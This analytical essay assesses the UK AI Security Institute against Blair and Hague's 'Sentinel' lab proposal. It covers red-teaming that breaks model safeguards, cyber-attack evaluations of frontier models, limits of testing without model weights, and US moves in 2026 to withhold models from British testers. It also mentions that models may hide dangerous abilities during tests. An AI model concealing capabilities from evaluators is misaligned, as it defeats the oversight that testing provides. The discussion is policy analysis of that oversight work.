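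It is harder to judge whether the AI Security Institute meets the red line on freedom. When the government appointed Hogarth, it promised the Taskforce the "same agility and delegated authority" as the team that had bought Covid vaccines. But the institute has described itself as a directorate of the science department, which makes it part of the civil service and not an independent body. Its freedoms, unlike ARIA's, do not come from an Act of Parliament. A prime minister would have to change the law to abolish ARIA, whereas ministers have renamed the institute and moved it to another department without doing so.

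The institute has recruited well despite its pay. Its staff include well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages to join. Blair and Hague were right that public-sector pay would be an obstacle, but they underestimated how many people would accept less money for this kind of work. The institute can also offer experience that is hard to get elsewhere, and some of its staff may return to industry. The New York Times reports that some people call the job a government "tour of duty", the phrase Blair and Hague used for their year-long exchanges.

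Hogarth knows the AI industry well as an investor and the founder of a music start-up, but not as the leader of a research laboratory. In May 2026 the interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly a senior AI official at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. By November the Institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Leung had given up her full-time post at the end of September to become vice-chair, for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This is a lot of leadership change in one year for a body whose legal position depends on ministers.

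The government guarded against regulatory capture more carefully than Blair and Hague, who had proposed no safeguard against it at Sentinel. Hogarth had been an early backer of Anthropic, and his agreement with the government required him to sell his holdings in companies that build foundation models. He told The New York Times that this was an "expensive" choice. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to perhaps $900 billion by May 2026.

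### Which of Sentinel's objectives it pursues

The institute comes closest to meeting Sentinel's first objective, finding ways to examine and control advanced AI. Its red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, sends models thousands of automated prompts until their safeguards fail. In 2026 the team took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips. The institute's staff have found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model they have tested, and they report these to the companies, which try to fix them. They keep much of their research private, as Blair and Hague expected Sentinel to do.

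The work has also supported one of Blair and Hague's central arguments, that regulating AI requires research. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME in early 2025 that the science of evaluations was not strong enough to "confidently rule out all risks". Tests can reveal dangers, but a model that passes them may still be dangerous. The founding paper had likewise stated that the institute would not declare any system safe.

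Sentinel's second objective was to advise the UK and its partners about frontier AI. The institute advises British and allied governments, and it housed the staff for an international report on the science of AI safety chaired by Yoshua Bengio, whose laboratory Blair and Hague had held up as a model. In November 2026 the institute's directors gave the kind of warning that Blair and Hague had imagined, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and the directors thought that AI improving itself without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". They believed, with a great deal of uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them.

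Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This time expert advice reached a prime minister quickly, which had not happened with language models before ChatGPT. Blair and Hague also wanted Sentinel to help coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary. The institute can warn ministers of a problem, but governments and companies would have to agree to slow down.

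The AI Security Institute has given less attention to the third objective, funding other kinds of AI that people could understand and control more easily. Its founding paper allowed for "novel approaches to safer AI systems" where other researchers were neglecting them, but the examples were modest, such as stopping personalised assistants from showing people only what they already agree with. The institute says its grants for research into solutions total more than £15 million, which would cover little of the cost of developing a rival to large language models.

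ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme comes nearer to this objective. It funds work on mathematical models and proofs that could guarantee how an AI system will behave in a particular setting. But it covers part of the third objective, since it aims mainly to put checks around powerful AI, whereas Blair and Hague wanted new algorithms that might replace language models. Blair and Hague had predicted that ARIA's leaders would probably turn to AI without being told to, which is what happened. Leaving the work to ARIA also has an advantage over their design, because the institute does not have to judge the safety of systems it invented.

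### The biosecurity laboratory

In October 2026 the government announced a second public laboratory, the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will receive £100 million to detect biological threats using AI. Its purpose is narrower than Sentinel's. The laboratory is part of a package of about £600 million, mostly for defence against health and security threats from AI, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). The package also includes £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he wanted the laboratory to become a major global institution.

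OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in model credits, which are prepaid use of their models, to the wider biosecurity programme. At face value, this is twice the laboratory's public funding, but the real cost to the companies is likely to be lower because they set the price of the credits. The credits give British scientists access to very capable models without the expense of training them, but they also make a national security programme reliant on products from two American companies. Blair and Hague wanted a public laboratory partly so that the state would depend less on such firms. The biosecurity laboratory has these companies as suppliers, and examining their models is not its main job.

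### The Tony Blair Institute's donors

Critics of the Tony Blair Institute argue that its donors influence its advice on technology. Its largest donor is Larry Ellison, a co-founder of Oracle, an American company that sells databases and cloud computing, and the institute has enthusiastically promoted the use of data and AI in government. The institute says that it keeps its intellectual independence and that donors do not decide its policies.

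Parts of the June 2023 report would have suited technology companies, whatever the motive behind them. Blair and Hague wanted ten times as much new public computing capacity as the government was planning, and more advice from global technology firms. They also proposed a light code of conduct for industry staff and offering public data to companies that cooperated with Sentinel.

The criticism fits Sentinel poorly, because someone trying to protect AI developers from scrutiny would be unlikely to propose a laboratory to examine their models. A critic could reply that Oracle's main interest was in selling computing power, and that a laboratory with a budget like DeepMind's would have needed a lot of it. Large companies can also cope with compulsory testing more easily than small ones, as the investor who wrote the Air Street notes had argued about licensing. These are reasons to read the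 proposal carefully, but they are not evidence that a donor shaped it.

In September 2024 the Tony Blair Institute published a paper on keeping the government's AI Safety Institute independent. This is in tension with its 2023 report, which recommended that the head of the Taskforce answer directly to the prime minister. Reporting to the prime minister gives a small body influence in government and protects it from other departments, but it also makes it easier for a prime minister to discourage politically inconvenient findings. When the AI Security Institute moved into Burnham's own office in 2026, it gained that influence and protection but no new legal safeguard against pressure from the prime minister.

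## Access to frontier models and the plan for an international regulator

### The 2023 agreement and the request for weights

Sentinel could only have examined models that companies agreed to open to it. When Blair and Hague published the proposal, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already made a voluntary agreement with Sunak's government to give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. TIME calls it the first agreement of its kind in the world.

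Officials had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details. A small team in Downing Street still had to find out whether Britain would get the model weights, and whether the models would run on secure government computers or be accessed remotely on the companies' own machines.

In the following weeks the government asked for the weights, and the companies refused. The weights were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. If the companies gave the weights to one government, others would ask too, including undemocratic ones. British officials soon realised that a chat interface was enough for the tests they had in mind. They decided that they needed the companies' goodwill more than the weights, so they dropped the request and privately conceded it had been a mistake.

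The companies would probably have refused Sentinel too. The strict security that Blair and Hague wanted might have eased the companies' fear of theft, but it would not have removed their fear of setting a precedent. Bringing in other countries would have made that fear worse, because each new member might have expected the same access. Blair and Hague suggested offering companies public data in return, which seems a small reward for handing over their models.

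Under a compromise between the two sides, the government's testers would use models running on the companies' computers. Company staff could have watched the tests and adjusted a model to hide unsafe behaviour, so the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to make individual testers identify themselves. The testers agreed not to enter classified information. To find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, they would ask it about a harmless one. Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, told TIME that a model able to give detailed advice about the harmless virus could do the same for the dangerous one.

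This arrangement has weaknesses. Testers have to trust that a company is keeping no logs. A substitute question can measure a model's general skill, but not whether it has learned a particular secret, such as a detail of nuclear weapons design. Officials had considered using government hardware partly so that they could test for such knowledge.

### What tests without weights can establish

A model that does nothing dangerous in a test may still have dangerous abilities. It may be hiding them, or the testers may not have found the prompts that reveal them. Researchers with the model's weights could study its inner workings for signs of hidden abilities, or retrain the model to bring them out.

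Irving told TIME in early 2025 that only companies could run some of the experiments needed to rule out a dangerous behaviour, given the access the institute had then. But the institute did not yet have the staff or equipment to study model weights, so the refusal to share them hindered its work less than it might seem. Irving said the institute would ask again, "more intensely", if it needed the weights.

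The companies have since provided other kinds of access to their models. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI gave the institute versions of its models without guardrails, unreleased prototypes of safeguards, and access to its internal monitoring models, according to the security news site CyberScoop. Testers can learn much more from a model without guardrails, because they can see what it is able to do when it does not refuse. They still have to trust the company that it is otherwise the same model the public will use.

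### What the access produced

By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, including at least three before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two people with knowledge of the Gemini test told TIME that it found no significant new risks. The British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested a version of Claude and found it better than any earlier model at software tasks that might speed up AI research. The British institute often did not disclose whether companies had acted on its findings, citing security and intellectual property, so it is difficult for outsiders to tell how much the testing has improved safety.

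In 2026 the AI Security Institute published two sets of results on cyber-attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, covered an Anthropic model. The model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve a year earlier. It also became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. It completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the results do not show whether it could attack a well-defended system.

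The institute then built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, by December, two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest network in every completed run. This network had stronger security, and its designers had not deliberately planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The newer of the two successful models, GPT-6.2 Astra, took just over five hours without human help, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The network still had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. OpenAI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the public could not expect the same performance.

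These tests gave the government specific evidence about dangerous abilities, as Blair and Hague had hoped a public laboratory would. But they also thought a government had to be able to predict AI to regulate it, and the institute has had less success with prediction. In April its staff warned that test networks without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, but the speed of progress still surprised them eight months later, Geo News reports. Even a well-staffed laboratory that can quickly tell ministers what a new model can do may be unable to predict the abilities of the next one.

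### The dispute of September 2026

All this work depended on the companies' consent, and events in 2026 showed that the US government's consent mattered too. In June, Washington used export controls to block foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* explains. Sir Keir Starmer, then prime minister, asked for a British exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The controls ended on 30 June. By mid-July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

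On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first giving it to the AI Security Institute. The Financial Times reported that no company had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners. It gave no public reason for leaving out the institute. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

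Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that OpenAI, by contrast, let the institute test GPT-6 Astra that week before the public launch, although it classed the model's cyber abilities as "critical". When journalists asked about Anthropic, the Cabinet Office pointed to this test and did not criticise Anthropic.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from the British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and gave another reason: "Because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report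 to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

The official also told Politico that this had been US policy for every new frontier model. The British test of GPT-6 Astra three weeks earlier seems to contradict that, unless US agencies had already finished with the model.

Anthropic appeared to have complied. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the September launches as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. OpenAI declined to comment, and the press reports do not establish whether it withheld Sol and Luna.

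On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and developers could again share models with the institute before release. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately confirmed this to Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The institute's December work on GPT-6.2 Astra does show that it had access to a new OpenAI model with its cyber safeguards off. But the September request ended after less than three weeks without any public explanation, so Britain has no assurance that it will not be repeated.

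### Whether money or a law would have helped

A larger budget would probably not have given the institute more access. Bloomberg already described it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said it had more capacity than its American counterpart and called Anthropic's decision a "worrying precedent". The White House's stated reasons were the security of US systems and the companies' nationality, and more British spending would have changed neither. Extra money could have paid for specialists to study weights, but doubts about British expertise were not why the companies had refused to share them.

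A British law requiring companies to submit frontier models for testing before selling them in the UK might have helped in some cases. In June, Anthropic would still have had to obey the US export controls. The law would also have done little about Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic at first offered it only to American organisations. The law would have mattered more for the models launched on 22 September. The press described the White House's message as a request, and a company with a legal duty in Britain would have had a good reason to turn it down. If the company had complied with the request instead, it would have had to delay its British launch.

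Successive governments have preferred cooperation. In October 2023, Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate, partly because ministers could not write sensible laws for a technology they did not yet understand. Labour promised before the 2024 election to put binding rules on the few companies building the most powerful models, but no such rules had reached Parliament by January 2025, and companies were still not required to give British testers access in September 2026. TIME suggests that ministers were cautious because they hoped AI would help a struggling economy, and because the companies could expand in Britain or leave.

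The best case for legislation is that voluntary cooperation puts the testers in a weak position. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wrote after the Mythos 5.1 decision that an institute that relies on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth". Irving had told TIME, more gently, that in a "purely voluntary regime" the institute could hardly avoid trying to preserve its relations with the companies. Testers might then be reluctant to publish a result that embarrassed a company.

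Sunak's argument is somewhat weaker now that the institute can identify serious abilities. Parliament could also require companies to give testers access without deciding in advance which results should block a launch. But the risk of a hostile American reaction has grown. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, was already blaming Britain's loss of early access to American software on its regulation of online speech. On balance, a narrow duty to give testers access to models sold in Britain looks worthwhile, but it would not give ministers power over models that Washington keeps in the United States.

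In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present a more drastic proposal to Parliament, a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI that would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain. It would also require the government to monitor and restrict possible precursors, Jones reports. The ban would not apply to laboratories in California, where the problem of access to frontier models begins.

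### The international regulator

Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel to take on the international regulation of AI within five years, or by mid-2028. At the end of 2026, national institutes cooperate through a network. The British and American institutes, for example, have run joint evaluations. The network has no regulatory powers, so it cannot compel a company to submit a model or delay a launch.

The United States mattered most to the plan because the leading AI companies are American. Blair and Hague had expected its government to hesitate, but by 2026 it was reviewing models and deciding who could use them. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that after the Mythos 5.1 decision, some people in Britain feared that only the US government would conduct such reviews. A government that controls access to the models has little reason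 to give that power to a laboratory in London.

Burnham has a more modest plan to pursue a global code for AI during the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. The G20 includes both China and the United States, so a code could cover more of the important developers than Blair and Hague's initial group of allies. But the G20 works by consensus and has no inspectors. Its members would also have to persuade Donald Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements. His position may be shifting, since his AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. A common rule on reporting incidents would be a plausible start for the code, though it would fall far short of the regulator Blair and Hague envisaged.

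### The Tony Blair Institute's 2026 paper on sovereignty

The Tony Blair Institute now puts more weight on bargaining with foreign suppliers. Its January 2026 paper, *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, was written by government technology advisers and defines AI sovereignty as "strategic agency, not self-sufficiency", according to the institute's press release, *AI isolationism “would be a mistake”* (2026). The paper recommends a framework called "Control, Steer, Depend", under which a government would control some parts of AI itself, try to influence others and rely on outsiders for the rest. In his foreword, Blair writes that countries can renew their sovereignty by using AI widely and negotiating their place in the world with "clarity and ambition".

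The 2026 paper's advice is a clear departure from the state-owned AI that Blair and Hague proposed in February 2023. It is closer to the Sentinel proposal, since the June 2023 report already assumed that companies would build the leading models and that Britain would negotiate to examine them. The intended readers also differ, as the 2026 paper advises governments in general, while Blair and Hague were advising one that they thought could lead the world. Even so, they wanted Britain to found a laboratory that other countries would join, whereas the 2026 advice is mostly about managing dependence well.

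Five months after the paper came out, the answer of "zero chance" showed that a close American ally might have little room to negotiate. Keegan McBride, the Tony Blair Institute's director of science, technology and AI policy, wrote on LinkedIn in September that any British AI strategy relying on the AI Security Institute beyond the next two years "is unserious", The Next Web reports. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and may see foreign testing institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

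Another of the Tony Blair Institute's 2026 papers, *Open source AI critical for middle powers global standing*, urges countries such as Britain and Japan to reduce that dependence by making open-source AI a national priority. If a developer publishes a model's weights, British researchers can keep a copy and study it without anyone's permission, which is the kind of access the government failed to get in 2023. They would still need permission to test the closed models that worried Blair and Hague most.
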